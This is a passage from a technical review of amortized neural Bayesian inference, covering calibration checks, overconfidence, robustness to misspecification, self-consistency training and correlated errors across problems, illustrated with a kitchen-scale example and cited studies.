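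Both tests need hundreds or thousands of posteriors. At the factory's two minutes per MCMC run, a thousand simulated scales would take 33 hours, while the trained network needs 100 seconds. A sequential method has to start again for each dataset, and the test result is also less informative. Hermans and colleagues point out that repeated sequential runs test the training procedure, whereas the same test on an amortized network checks the network that will analyse the real data.

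### Why a pass on average is not enough

A network that ignores the reading and outputs the prior, N(0, 1), for every scale passes both tests perfectly but is useless for estimating a scale's offset. Its 90% region runs from −1.64 to 1.64 and contains 90% of the offsets, and its ranks are uniform.

One way to detect a network that returns the prior is to average log q(θ | x) − log p(θ) over simulated pairs, which measures how much the network has learned from the data. In the scales example, this average is 0.35 for the exact posterior and zero for the network that returns the prior. Säilynoja and colleagues recommend ranking the log-likelihood log p(x | θ) instead of θ itself, a method introduced in a 2023 paper by Modrák and others. The true offset makes the reading more likely than a draw from the exact posterior does in half of all comparisons, and more likely than a draw from the prior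 does in about 70% of them.

Errors can also cancel when a test averages over all readings. The half-trained network, whose slope is 0.4 instead of 0.5, estimates offsets that are too low for positive readings and too high for negative ones. The average rank is 0.58 for scales that read 2 and 0.42 for scales that read −2, but 0.5 over all scales. Expected coverage is 89.3%, and distinguishing this from 90% takes nearly 8,000 simulated scales. Yet at a rare reading of 5, the network's 90% region contains the offset only 82% of the time.

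### Overconfidence in every method tested

Hermans and colleagues applied the coverage test to seven simulators. One was an artificial problem, and the others modelled particle collisions, a spreading infection, a queue, predators and prey, streams of stars, and gravitational waves from merging black holes. They tested two amortized methods (the posterior network and the ratio classifier) and five methods that fit one observation at a time (the sequential versions of posterior, likelihood and ratio estimation, and two forms of ABC). Training sets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations.

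Each amortized network could be checked on at least 5,000 new simulated datasets. For the non-amortized methods, the whole procedure was repeated on 300 datasets per training budget, enough to measure 90% coverage to within about two percentage points. Even so, evaluating a non-amortized method took about 2,800 processor-days, compared with 200 for an amortized one. The non-amortized methods took too much computation to test on the two astronomy simulators.

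Every method was overconfident on at least one simulator. Overconfidence was usually worse with few simulations, but running many did not guarantee conservative regions. Sequential methods tended to be more overconfident than amortized ones, especially with small simulation budgets, where researchers most want to use them. Hermans and colleagues suspect that this happens because a bad early round affects later simulations, but they did not test this explanation separately. ABC could also be overconfident, even though it used the full data without a learned summary. It accepts simulations that only roughly match the observation, and it can accept too few to locate the edges of a region.

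They also averaged the posteriors of five networks trained on the same simulations from different random starting weights. The average always had higher coverage than a typical single network. Suppose each network for the scales has a variance of 1/4 and an error in its mean with variance 0.1, independent of the other networks' errors. A single network's 90% regions cover 71% of offsets. Averaging adds the disagreement between the networks to the variance, which raises the coverage to about 81%. It doesn't correct an error that all five share, and some ensembles in the study were still overconfident. Training each network on a different random resample of the simulations helped less consistently, perhaps because each network was trained on fewer distinct examples.

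The study covered problems with at most three inferred parameters. It predicted similar or worse results in higher dimensions but did not measure them. The networks are several years old, so the exact coverage figures are weak evidence about current ones. The study still shows that a network can minimise the right loss and be overconfident after finite training.

### Networks designed to be conservative

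Delaunoy, a joint first author of the coverage study, developed two remedies in the thesis *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*. The first, balancing, is simplest for the ratio method's classifier, which separates matched from mismatched pairs of θ and x. For the exact classifier d(x, θ), the average outputs over matched and mismatched pairs add up to the integral of p(x, θ), which is 1. Balancing penalises a trained classifier when its two averages do not add up to 1. For any classifier d̂ that meets this condition, the average of d/d̂ over matched pairs is at least 1, so in this average sense d̂ is no more certain of a true match than d.

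A classifier that always outputs 1/2 also meets the condition, and it corresponds to returning the prior, so balancing relies on the ordinary loss to make the posterior informative. The thesis extends the idea to posterior networks and reports that balanced methods were often close to calibrated or underconfident. This is an experimental finding. The balancing condition, like coverage, concerns averages over simulated data.

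The second remedy is for simulators too slow to supply many training examples. It replaces the single set of network weights with a probability distribution over weights, as in a Bayesian neural network. When the simulations don't determine the weights well, averaging over this distribution widens the posterior. The thesis develops a prior over weights for this method and finds that the resulting networks are less overconfident than comparable ordinary ones.

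### Checking near the dataset in hand

An analyst with one real dataset cares less about average calibration over the prior than about calibration for data like these. Säilynoja and colleagues propose posterior SBC, which starts from the real data y_obs:

1. Draw θ′ from the network's posterior given y_obs.
2. Simulate a new dataset y from θ′.
3. Run the network on y and y_obs together, and draw from the resulting posterior.
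4. Compute the rank of θ′ among these draws, and repeat from step 1.

The test uses the fact that Bayesian updating can proceed in stages. The posterior given y_obs serves as the prior for y, so θ′ and the new draws should have the same distribution. Suppose a network is exact for two readings, but its posterior mean for one reading has a slope of 0.4 instead of 0.5. For a scale that read 2, it outputs N(0.8, 1/2). After a second reading y, consistent updating would give a mean of (1.6 + y)/3, but the network gives (2 + y)/3. The new draws are therefore 0.13 grams higher than θ′ on average, and the mean rank of θ′ is 0.44 instead of 0.5. About 80 repetitions are enough to see the difference, since the test is run only at y_obs and errors at other readings can't cancel the error there.

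Posterior SBC requires a network that accepts twice as many observations as the real dataset contains, unless the analyst uses only part of the data in the first step. Säilynoja and colleagues tried it on two models that combine decision times with brain signals, training one network per model on simulated experiments of 50 to 150 observations. Both networks passed ordinary SBC. On two real datasets, posterior SBC found minor problems with the first network for one dataset and none for the other. It found that the second network's estimates of the average time a person takes to process what they see were severely miscalibrated on both datasets.

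A failure of ordinary simulation-based calibration (SBC) may not matter. In a predator-prey model fitted by MCMC, ordinary SBC indicated a problem, but posterior SBC on historical records of hare and lynx pelts did not. The prior allowed populations that never occur, and the sampler had trouble only with those.

Säilynoja and colleagues describe passing posterior SBC as necessary but not sufficient. A network that returns the prior however much data it is given is perfectly consistent, so the ranks of θ′ alone miss the failure, as in ordinary SBC. They consider it very unlikely that a biased method would stay consistent as data are added. That seems right for accidental errors, but a network can also be consistent with the wrong assumptions. After the factory changes supplier, the old network still updates correctly from the old prior, so it passes posterior SBC while giving wrong answers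 for every new scale.

### Two ways to be wrong about unfamiliar data

All of these tests use data from the simulator, and the real process may differ from it. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2025) calls a model misspecified if the distribution of real data differs from the distribution the model generates. It defines a simulation gap as a difference between the real data and the finite set of simulations. Such a gap can exist even when the model is correct, because the simulations may not cover every region the model allows.

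When a scale reads 6 grams, a converged MCMC chain samples from N(3, 1/2), however improbable the reading was, because the Metropolis-Hastings rule evaluates the prior and the likelihood at that reading. A trained network's training data contained almost no such readings, so its output depends on how its learned function extrapolates. Kühmichel and colleagues warn that this output may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update of the model.

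The distinction matters even when the model is wrong. If the inspector used a dirty test weight, N(3, 1/2) is a bad estimate of the offset. But it follows from the stated assumptions, so a colleague can question them and recompute. An extrapolated answer doesn't follow from stated assumptions, and its error bars don't describe anyone's uncertainty.

Mishra and colleagues show the failure on a problem equivalent to ten kitchen scales at once. Each of ten unknowns has the prior N(0, 1) and one reading with noise of variance 1, so the exact posteriors are again N(x/2, 1/2). They trained a network on 1,024 simulated sets of ten readings. When all ten test readings were close to 2, the network's posterior collapsed to almost zero variance, even though the model could have produced these readings. A reading of 2 is ordinary for one scale, and about 3% of simulated sets lie as far from zero overall,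 but hardly any have ten high readings together.

Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024), in *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, found both kinds of error. They first trained a network to estimate the mean of a normal distribution, then added one false reading to each dataset. The network's estimate moved by nearly the same amount as the exact posterior mean. With ten genuine readings, a false reading of 100 shifts the exact posterior mean by 100/12, or about 8.3. The network is accurate here, and the error comes from the model, which does not allow for a reading that wrong.

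Their second test used the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries. The model includes a non-decision time, the part of each response spent seeing the stimulus and moving the hand, which must be shorter than the fastest response. One false response among 200 distorted the estimates. Very fast false responses lowered the estimated non-decision time and raised the estimated distance between the boundaries. With several false responses of 0.01 seconds, the network's posterior mean for the non-decision time was negative, which is impossible under the model because it allows only positive times.

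### Detecting unfamiliar data

The BayesFlow software of Kühmichel and colleagues uses the summary network to compute summaries of the real dataset and of many simulated ones. Any standard outlier score can then measure how unusual the real dataset's summary is. For single readings, a reading of 6 would stand out, and the analyst would know not to rely on the network. If the likelihood is available, the analyst can run MCMC on such a dataset instead, which gives the model's posterior but does not correct the model.

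A summary can also hide the mismatch. If a model assumes that ten readings of one scale have noise of variance 1, its posterior depends only on their sum and number. Five readings of 5 grams and five of −5 grams add up to zero, the most typical value, although such noise would practically never produce them. The better a summary network discards information irrelevant to the posterior, the more evidence against the model it may discard. In this example the network's answer is still the model's posterior, but the misspecification goes unnoticed. A check on the raw data, such as the spread of the readings, would catch it.

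### Training on contaminated simulations

Wu and colleagues made their networks robust by contaminating the training data. With probability 10%, they replaced each simulated observation with a draw from a much wider distribution, but kept the original parameters as the training target. For estimating the mean of a normal distribution, a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values, worked best. The resulting network still followed moderate observations but gave almost no weight to extreme ones. Its response closely matched Tukey's biweight, a classical robust method that statisticians designed by hand.

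For the drift-diffusion model, the original network's estimates went badly wrong when even one of the 100 responses in a condition was false. The network trained with Cauchy contamination tolerated about 25% false responses, but its estimates were less precise on clean data. The loss in efficiency, measured by the posterior variance, was about 9% for the normal mean and up to 43% for the drift-diffusion model. The drift-diffusion estimates were also 12% to 24% less accurate, depending on the parameter.

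The results also depend on the type of contamination used in training. A network trained with false responses spread evenly between 0 and 20 seconds resisted slow outliers best and lost less accuracy on clean data, but it broke down earlier with fast outliers. A researcher therefore needs to know roughly what the bad data look like. The network also approximates the posterior of a larger model, in which some responses are false, instead of the posterior of the original model.

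Wu and colleagues then analysed an experiment in which three people judged the brightness of patterns and were sometimes told to be fast and sometimes to be accurate. Psychologists expect people to set their boundaries closer together when they hurry. On the raw data, only the robust network recovered this pattern. The standard network underestimated the non-decision time of two participants and put their boundaries too far apart. The robust network gave consistent results whether or not the researchers first removed responses faster than 0.2 seconds or slower than 2.5 seconds. This agreement is encouraging, but the participants' true parameters are unknown, so the test relies on the expected pattern.

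Another way to change the question is to give the data less weight. Sun, Nicholls and Lee (2026), in *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation*, train one network for the whole family of tempered posteriors, which are proportional to

p(θ) p(x | θ)^β

The tempered posterior equals the ordinary posterior at β = 1 and approaches the prior as β falls to zero. For the scale that read 6, β = 1/2 gives N(2, 2/3) instead of N(3, 1/2). The network takes β as an input, so the analyst can try several values without retraining. On four benchmark problems, the network was competitive over a wide range of β with MCMC methods that must be rerun for each dataset and each value of β. Tempering lowers the weight of good and bad observations alike, and the analyst still has to choose β.

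### The algebra of self-consistency

Mishra and colleagues keep the original target and train the network to reach it on real data as well. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

p(x) = p(θ) p(x | θ) / p(θ | x)

The left side does not depend on θ, so the ratio on the right must be the same for every θ. If a network's output q replaces the exact posterior, the ratio generally varies. The self-consistency loss is the variance of its logarithm,

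Var[log p(θ) + log p(x | θ) − log q(θ | x)]

over values of θ drawn from q. The loss uses only x, the prior and the likelihood, so it works on real data whose true parameters nobody knows.

If the loss is zero, the ratio equals some constant A, so q(θ | x) = p(θ) p(x | θ) / A. Over θ, q integrates to 1 and the numerator integrates to p(x), so A must equal p(x) and q is the exact posterior. This holds for any x, including data the model would almost never generate. This loss and the usual simulation loss therefore have the same ideal solution, and adding them together requires no compromise. Mishra and colleagues still need the simulation loss, because self-consistency training alone is unstable when q starts out very wrong.

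If the network outputs N(2, 1/2) for the scale that read 6, the ratio is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ at θ = 2 and 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ at θ = 3. With the exact posterior, N(3, 1/2), the ratio is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ at both values. If the network outputs N(m, 1/2), the loss is (6 − 2m)²/2, which is 2 at m = 2 and zero at m = 3. Gradient descent therefore moves the mean towards 3, although the offset of the scale is unknown.

The average under q of the quantity inside the variance is the ELBO. The loss shares a weakness with reverse-KL fitting. For the posterior with peaks at −3 and 3, a network that outputs N(3, 1) misses the peak at −3 but has a loss of only about 0.01.

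### What self-consistency training achieved

In the problem with ten unknowns, Mishra and colleagues added 32 unlabelled datasets with readings centred on 3. The network then gave almost exact posteriors for test readings of 2 and for readings far beyond 3. Even four unlabelled datasets clearly improved the results. Unlabelled data centred on zero, like the simulations, did not have this effect, so the extra data must differ from the simulated data to produce it. With 100 unknowns, the gain was smaller but still substantial.

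They also fitted a forecasting model to yearly air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the network's posteriors and Stan's for two of the five parameters. A lower distance is better.

| Training data | Dependence on the previous year | Noise level (log) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 simulations | 0.161 | 0.304 |
| Simulations and 4 countries | 0.070 | 0.282 |
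| Simulations and 8 countries | 0.054 | 0.170 |
| Simulations and all 15 countries | 0.009 | 0.011 |

The last row shows how closely the network can match MCMC on data it has trained on. That is useful, but it is closer to refining the answers for 15 known problems than to amortization. The rows for four and eight countries are better evidence about new data, although their averages include the training countries. They show a clear gain for one parameter and a modest gain for the other.

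Self-consistency training needs a likelihood that can be evaluated, which excludes many simulators. Mishra and colleagues also tried learning the likelihood with a second network. Self-consistency still helped, but the errors were larger, especially in the posterior's standard deviation. With a learned likelihood, the loss no longer identifies the right answer, because it is also zero when the posterior network returns the prior and the likelihood network returns a constant. The loss also requires evaluating the density of q many times during training, which makes flow matching and diffusion models impractical.

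Even when everything works, the network only gives the posterior that a converged MCMC run would give. When the factory changes supplier, self-consistency training on the new readings with the old prior keeps the slope at 1/2, although the correct slope is now 0.8. The training corrects the network's errors in approximating the model's posterior, but not errors in the model itself, such as the outdated prior.

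### Forgetting earlier data

Real data often arrive in batches, and training on each new batch can undo what the network learned from earlier ones. In *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026) first trained a network on simulations and then applied the self-consistency loss to one dataset after another. The first experiment fitted a regression with five predictors to one simulated dataset and nine real ones from different fields. After the last dataset, the network performed worse across the sequence than it had after training on simulations alone.

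They tried two remedies. Replay keeps a few earlier datasets and includes them in every later round of training. Elastic weight consolidation stores no data, but adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered before:

(λ/2) Σ_j W_j (Φ_j − Φ_j*)²

Here Φ_j is a network weight, Φ_j* is its value after an earlier dataset, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. W_j is the average squared gradient of the self-consistency loss on that dataset, so it is large for weights that strongly affected the earlier answers. Replay worked better than this penalty. In the regression experiment, storing one subset of 100 observations per dataset was enough to bring the posteriors much closer to those from MCMC. The weight penalty prevented the worst forgetting but was only slightly better than training on simulations alone. Combining the two worked about as well as replay alone.

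The air-traffic data gave a similar result, with the 15 countries arriving one at a time and eight of them kept for replay. In a third experiment, on eight studies of attention, plain sequential training did not cause marked forgetting. Mishra and colleagues suggest that these studies were too similar to cause forgetting without replay, since all had average accuracy between 90% and 95% and similar response times.

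Training the network on each dataset just before analysing it, without trying to preserve earlier answers, was also accurate. But each update adds to the computation per problem, which amortization was meant to reduce. All of these versions also need an explicit prior and likelihood, and Mishra and colleagues leave open whether such sequential training can work for simulators that have neither.

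## Errors that recur across problems

Calibration tests and better training can shrink a network's errors, but the remaining errors all come from the same set of weights. If those errors shift many answers in the same direction, averaging over more problems does not remove the shift.

### One wrong slope and a thousand scales

Suppose the factory's network has the right variance but a slope of 0.45 instead of 0.5. For a reading x it outputs N(0.45x, 1/2), while the exact posterior is N(x/2, 1/2). The KL divergence between two Gaussians with equal variances is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance, which gives

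(0.05x)² / (2 × ½) = 0.0025x²

Since x² averages 2 in training, the average error is 0.005 nats, but it reaches 0.09 nats at a reading of 6 grams. The 90% regions contain 89.8% of the true offsets, so a coverage test would need more than 100,000 simulated scales to detect the error.

Now the inspector sends a workshop every scale that reads more than 1.2 grams too high. These scales are about a fifth of production, and they read 2 grams too high on average. Choosing scales by their readings does not change the posterior given a reading, so the exact answers for 1,000 of these scales average 1 gram. The network's answers average 0.9 grams, and averaging over 10,000 scales or a million would not reduce this 0.1-gram error. If each answer instead had its own independent error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 grams, as answers from short MCMC runs might, the average over 1,000 scales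 would typically be off by 0.1/√1,000, or about 0.003 grams.

The wrong estimate also looks more certain with more scales. Someone who treats the 1,000 posteriors as independent would put the workshop's average offset at 0.90 ± 0.02 grams, which excludes the right answer by a wide margin.

Across all the scales the factory produces, positive and negative readings balance, so the network's average offset is correct. However, its answers imply that the offsets have a variance of 0.45² × 2 + 1/2 = 0.905, when the true variance is 1. Whether the error affects a conclusion therefore depends on the question and on which scales are selected.

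Errors need not be identical to cause trouble. If N errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance

σ²/N + ρσ²(N − 1)/N

which approaches ρσ² as N grows. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies this formula to teams of language models. With σ = 0.1 and a correlation of only 0.1, the average over 1,000 problems is typically off by 0.03, ten times the figure for independent errors. Those 1,000 problems are worth about ten independent ones.

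### Shared weights

The simplest cause of correlated errors is that every answer comes from the same weights, as in the scales example. The effect is stronger when one conclusion combines many outputs. If the inspector tests one scale n times, the network can process each reading separately, and the inspector can then multiply the resulting posteriors and divide out the extra copies of the prior. Exact posteriors would give the right answer. With the slope of 0.45, the combined variance is exactly right but the combined mean is 10% too low. For readings that average 2 grams, the mean is off by 0.14 posterior standard deviations after one reading and by 2 after a hundred.

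Compositional methods train on small groups of observations and combine the results. *Error analysis of a compositional score-based algorithm for simulation-based inference* (2025) points out that training can control the error for each observation, but that these errors accumulate in the sum as observations are added. *Compositional amortized inference for large-scale hierarchical Bayesian models* (2025) proposes an estimator that damps the accumulated error.

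Some shared errors partly cancel. *Amortized Inference for Correlated Discrete Choice Models via Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) studies a network that approximates the probability of each option a person might choose. Suppose two options are equally likely and the network gives 0.51 and 0.49. At the true parameter values, the overestimate and the underestimate nearly cancel, and the average log-likelihood is wrong by only 0.0002 per observation. At a wrong parameter value, where the model gives 0.5 but people pick the first option 80% of the time, the same network error shifts the average log-likelihood by 0.012. In general, the bias is proportional to the square of the network's error at the true parameter values, and to the error itself at other values.

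### Capacity spent on frequent problems

Errors on readings that are rare in training add almost nothing to the average loss. Only about 0.04% of simulated scales read more than 5 grams from zero. If the network were wrong by one nat on all of them, the average loss would rise by 0.0004, less than a tenth of the increase from the wrong slope. A user with many of these readings would get a poor result each time.

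*Neural posterior estimation of the line-of-sight and subhalo populations* (2025) reports an error of this kind in astronomy. The network was meant to infer how strong certain patterns were in the distribution of mass around gravitational lenses, which are galaxies that bend the light of objects behind them. Its training data contained mostly weak patterns, and it consistently underestimated the strong ones.

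### One answer feeding the next

An inspector who tests a drifting scale every day might use yesterday's estimate as today's prior mean. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues, 2026) works out how errors carry over from one estimate to the next. A small error in the prior mean shifts the posterior mean by that error times the ratio of the posterior variance to the prior variance. If that ratio is 1/2 and the network adds an error of 0.1 grams in the same direction every day, the total error settles at 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + …, or 0.2 grams. If the daily errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1 grams, the standard deviation of the total error settles at 0.115 grams. With a ratio of 0.9, the two figures are 1 gram and 0.23 grams.

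One method splits a large model's parameters into blocks, trains networks to draw some blocks given the current values of the others, and updates the remaining blocks by ordinary MCMC. Each pass through all the blocks, called a sweep, uses earlier draws as inputs to the networks, so errors can accumulate. Let D be the networks' KL errors, summed over the blocks and averaged over the exact posterior. If the chain starts from the exact posterior, the KL divergence from that posterior to the chain's distribution after t sweeps is at most tD. This guarantee weakens with every sweep, and a longer chain does not remove the bias because no acceptance step corrects the networks' draws.

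Stevenson and colleagues also prove that the result can be almost entirely wrong even when D is tiny. Their counterexample has two yes-or-no unknowns, A and B. Under the exact posterior, B is "yes" about 2% of the time. The learned update for A is exact when B is "no", but when B is "yes" it picks "yes" for A with probability 0.9999 instead of 0.5. A "yes" for A then makes "yes" for B almost certain, so the chain spends 98% of its time where B is "yes". D is still only 0.08 nats because the update is wrong only when B is "yes", which is rare under the exact posterior.

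In practice the damage was much milder in a model of bicycle hires in New York, where one network handled 1,600 combinations of station and week. The means of the shared parameters differed from Stan's by at most 0.26 posterior standard deviations. But a classifier given joint draws of all the parameters could always tell the two methods apart, which Stevenson and colleagues attribute to a small, consistent bias in one kind of station parameter. A bias of a tenth of a standard deviation is hard to detect in one parameter, but the same bias in 1,600 independent parameters shifts their average by four standard errors.

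### Many users, one network

PFNs share weights most widely. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that PFNs are the future of Bayesian prediction, describes how developers train a network once for a given prior. Everyone who downloads the network then uses the same weights. If a hundred workshops each estimate their average offset with the slope of 0.45, their results agree closely, and a review that pools them is wrong by the same 0.1 grams. The reviewer might take the agreement as evidence that the results are correct.

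Physicists have long dealt with the equivalent problem of an instrument whose calibration error affects every measurement. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* treats the shared error as another unknown and averages over it. This makes the results correlated, so their joint posterior is no longer the product of their separate posteriors. For the scales, if the analyst thought the slope might be off by about 0.05 either way, the errors for two scales that both read 2 grams would have a covariance of 0.01. A network that returns one posterior per scale omits that covariance.

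### A PFN against 24 Markov chains

Until recently, it was hard to measure how large a modern PFN's errors are. Earlier comparisons with exact answers used small problems, and in some, the MCMC run used as a check did worse than the network. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) built a harder test around TabICLv2, a PFN for tabular data, in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*

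TabICLv2's usual prior generates each table from a random causal graph with hidden variables and abrupt jumps, and its likelihood is intractable. Hülskamp and colleagues kept the part that generates the features, but assigned the binary labels with a small neural network whose weights are drawn from N(0, 1). MCMC can sample those weights. The weights do not depend on the features, so this prior is also separable, and the intended prediction is therefore the same as the target of PFN training.

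They trained new PFNs on this prior and tested them on 512 problems for each size of labelling network, with 4 to 4,096 labelled rows. For each problem, the reference pooled 24 chains, each with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps. The pooled predictions stopped improving after about 12 chains.

The PFN's predictions scored slightly worse than the reference's, and both were well calibrated on average from 64 rows upwards. Relative to the variation between chains, though, the PFN did worse as the dataset grew. Its KL divergence from the pooled reference was 1.7 times that of a single chain at 64 rows and 5.5 times at 4,096. At that size, more than a third of its predictions fell outside the range of all 24 chains. With fewer large tables in the training mix, the ratio at 4,096 rows rose to 11 and the share of predictions outside the range to two thirds.

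Most of the error comes from a small share of inputs. The worst tenth of inputs accounted for 60% to 66% of the total divergence at 64 rows and over 80% at 1,024 rows or more, while the worst tenth of problems accounted for at most a third. Hülskamp and colleagues suggest that these inputs are rare under the prior, so they hardly affect the training loss. Two findings support this. The error was larger for table sizes that training covered thinly, and it grew when they stretched the test features by factors of 1.5 to 3. But the divergence was also concentrated near the boundary between the two labels, where the chains disagree most too, so part of the measured error at any single input may come from the reference.

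### Shared and removable error

For the usual prior there is no MCMC reference, but one can train several PFNs independently and compare them. Let p be the exact prediction for one input, q₁, …, q_K the networks' predictions, and q̄ their average. For any outcome y, log p(y) cancels from the difference between the average network's error and the error of q̄:

average of [log p(y) − log q_k(y)] − [log p(y) − log q̄(y)] = log q̄(y) − average of log q_k(y)

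Averaging over outcomes drawn from p gives

average of KL(p ‖ q_k) = KL(p ‖ q̄) + Δ

where Δ is the average of the right-hand side above. The logarithm is concave, so Δ is never negative, and it is zero only when all the networks agree. Averaged over the prior, the first term is the shared error, which remains after pooling the networks, and Δ is the removable error. An older result for squared error has the same structure. *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011) credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby in 1995.

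Suppose the exact probability that a scale is faulty is 0.5, and two networks give 0.6 and 0.8. Their KL errors are 0.020 and 0.223, which average 0.122. Pooling their predictions gives 0.7, which has an error of 0.087. This is the shared error, and pooling removes the other 0.035. If the exact probability were 0.7, the networks would have no shared error, but they would disagree just as much, because their disagreement depends only on their outputs. Likewise, five networks that all learned a slope of 0.45 would agree perfectly even if that slope were wrong. Measuring the shared error requires the exact probability, but simulated data are enough to measure the removable error, which equals the improvement in log loss from pooling.

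Networks can share the same errors. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), on networks that predict quantities in particle physics, found that small networks had a bias that an ensemble could not remove. The bias became much smaller only when the networks were made more expressive.

### What more data, more capacity and ensembles achieve

Although simulated training data are unlimited, independently trained PFNs can still disagree in their predictions. Hülskamp and colleagues trained four networks at each of several amounts of simulated data. The part of the error due to limited data fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training datasets, as theory predicts. Disagreement, the share of predictions on which two networks choose different labels, fell quickly at first and then levelled off beyond about 10,000 datasets. After that point, TabICLv2's disagreement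 dropped only a little, from 9.1% to 7.6%. The plateau is less clear for nanoTabPFN, a small reimplementation of TabPFN, whose disagreement started at 6.7% and ended at 3.7%. Increasing TabICLv2 from 1.5 million to 9 million parameters reduced disagreement from 7.5% to 5.9%.

Ensembles reduce the removable part directly. On real classification datasets within the range of table sizes used in training, averaging four or eight networks improved the log predictive density (the average log-probability given to the correct label) by 1.7% to 3.1% compared with a typical member of the ensemble. The gains were similar beyond that range. An ensemble of networks of one size roughly matched a single network of the next size up. Sampling many sets of weights around one trained network helped much less.

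The gain persisted in an ensemble of eight full-size networks with 27.5 million parameters each. On 170 classification datasets, it was about 0.8% after each of three training stages, even though every network improved from stage to stage. Four networks gave about 85% of the gain from eight. The ensemble performed about as well as the official TabICLv2. Its networks can train in parallel, so training would take roughly 37% as long, but the ensemble needs about three times the computation for training and eight times as much for each use. For the factory, using eight networks instead of one would raise the break-even count from 301 scales to about 2,400.

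Disagreement may also help flag unfamiliar data. By one measure, the typical disagreement among the full-size networks was about four times as high on datasets outside the range of the training prior as on datasets within it. But low disagreement doesn't show that a prediction is right, as the example of the two faulty-scale networks shows.

### Correcting a shared error once

Because a recurring error is reproducible, one correction can sometimes fix it everywhere. The inspector can simulate 10,000 scales, run the network on all of them in 17 minutes, and plot the true offsets against the network's means. A line fitted to the points has a slope of about 1.11, with a standard error of 0.01. Multiplying every mean by 1.11, including those already reported, restores the slope of 0.5. No single correction works for 10,000 short MCMC runs with unrelated errors, so each needs a longer run.

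This works because the error is a simple function of something the inspector can observe, and because the simulated scales resemble the real ones. It is much less safe where simulations are scarce, as they are for readings above 6 grams. Stevenson and colleagues recommend checking calibration separately in different regions, then retraining with extra simulations where the network does badly. They refined the bicycle network in a similar way, using values from a pilot run, but some consistent bias remained.

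In *Lens Model Accuracy in the Expected LSST Lensed AGN Sample*, Venkatraman, Erickson and colleagues (2025) trained one network on 500,000 simulated images of gravitational lenses and applied it to 1,344 new simulated ones. The network's estimates of how steeply each lens galaxy's mass density falls from its centre were too high by 0.045 on average. They then combined the posteriors to infer the population's average steepness. Using the steepness estimates alone, the result was still too high by 0.042, so pooling over a thousand lenses removed almost none of the error. Independent errors as large as the typical posterior's standard deviation, 0.16, would have averaged out to less than 0.005.

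A network that estimated the steepness of gravitational lenses had an average error of only 0.01 on lenses drawn from its training distribution, but its estimates were too high on a test set with compact background galaxies. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the network, trained mostly on larger background galaxies, took the compact ones as a sign of steeper lenses. Using the posteriors for all the lens parameters jointly reduced the error to 0.01, because the correlations between parameters carried information that the steepness estimates lacked. The correction matters because overestimating the steepness would make the inferred expansion rate of the universe too high as well.

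An earlier study of gravitational lenses, *Hierarchical Inference With Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), used the inferred population to correct the individual posteriors. This restored nearly perfect calibration on one test set. On a test set shifted away from the training data, the correction removed only part of the overconfidence.

Another option is to build the correction into the simulator. Astronomers who measure the slight distortion of distant galaxies usually correct their estimates for bias afterwards. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Inferring Weak Lensing Shear* (2026) instead includes the sources of bias, such as overlapping galaxies and detector faults, in the training images. The results were accurate on test images from the same simulator, but this doesn't show what happens when the simulator is wrong. Where no single correction is enough, the method in *Amortized Bayesian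 Workflow* (2024) corrects problems one at a time with importance sampling and MCMC.

### Measuring the correlation directly

None of these studies reports how strongly one network's errors on different problems correlate. The lens study comes nearest, because it follows an average error from individual lenses into a population estimate, but it uses simulated data and a single network. Hülskamp and colleagues measure how errors concentrate on certain inputs and how far separate networks agree, but neither measurement gives the correlation between problems. Outside posterior inference, *Wrong Together* (2026) comes closer to separating errors shared by different models from errors repeated across problems. In its simulations of human users, 58% of the error variance was common to the different simulators, and 65% of that common part stayed constant across countries.

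Part of the difficulty is that most reported measures, including the KL divergence, discard the sign of the error. A network that is 0.1 grams too low on every scale scores the same as one that is 0.1 grams too low on half of them and 0.1 grams too high on the rest. A more direct test would compute the signed difference between the network's posterior mean and that of a long MCMC run on each of N problems, then check whether the average difference shrinks as fast as 1/√N, as expected if the errors were independent. The result would also depend on which problems are averaged. For the network with a slope of 0.45, the errors on two scales picked at random from production are uncorrelated, because the readings are independent and average zero, but nearly all the errors on the scales in the workshop have the same sign.

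## Experiments on people who answer related questions

Errors that carry over from one problem to the next can also indicate that people reuse their computations. Psychologists can test for this by asking two related questions in a row and checking whether a mistake in the first answer reappears in the second.

They had reason to expect people to reuse earlier answers. People often judge probabilities quickly and about as accurately as if they had applied Bayes' rule, although the exact computation can be enormous. Reuse would help to explain the speed. Gershman and Goodman give the example of a picture of a Dalmatian that most people find very hard to make out at first, but recognise instantly every time once they have seen the dog. Exact repeats are rare outside such demonstrations, because the head and eyes keep moving and each glance poses a slightly different problem. To save work, the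 mind would therefore have to adapt old answers to new questions, and it would carry over any errors in them.

### Officers who might defect

Gershman and Goodman told 146 people that an enemy was trying to bribe a group of military officers. The general at the top defects with probability 0.5. Every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if the officer directly above does, and with probability 0.3 otherwise. The simple question asked whether an officer M in the middle of the hierarchy would defect, given what M's two subordinates, X and Y, had done. The complex question asked about the general, L, given X, Y and the other middle officer, Z. The answer to the simple question is one step in computing the answer to the complex one. Suppose X, Y and Z have all defected, and let s be the answer to the simple question, the probability that M defects given X and Y. The probability that the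 general defects is then

[0.49s + 0.21(1 − s)] / [0.58s + 0.42(1 − s)]

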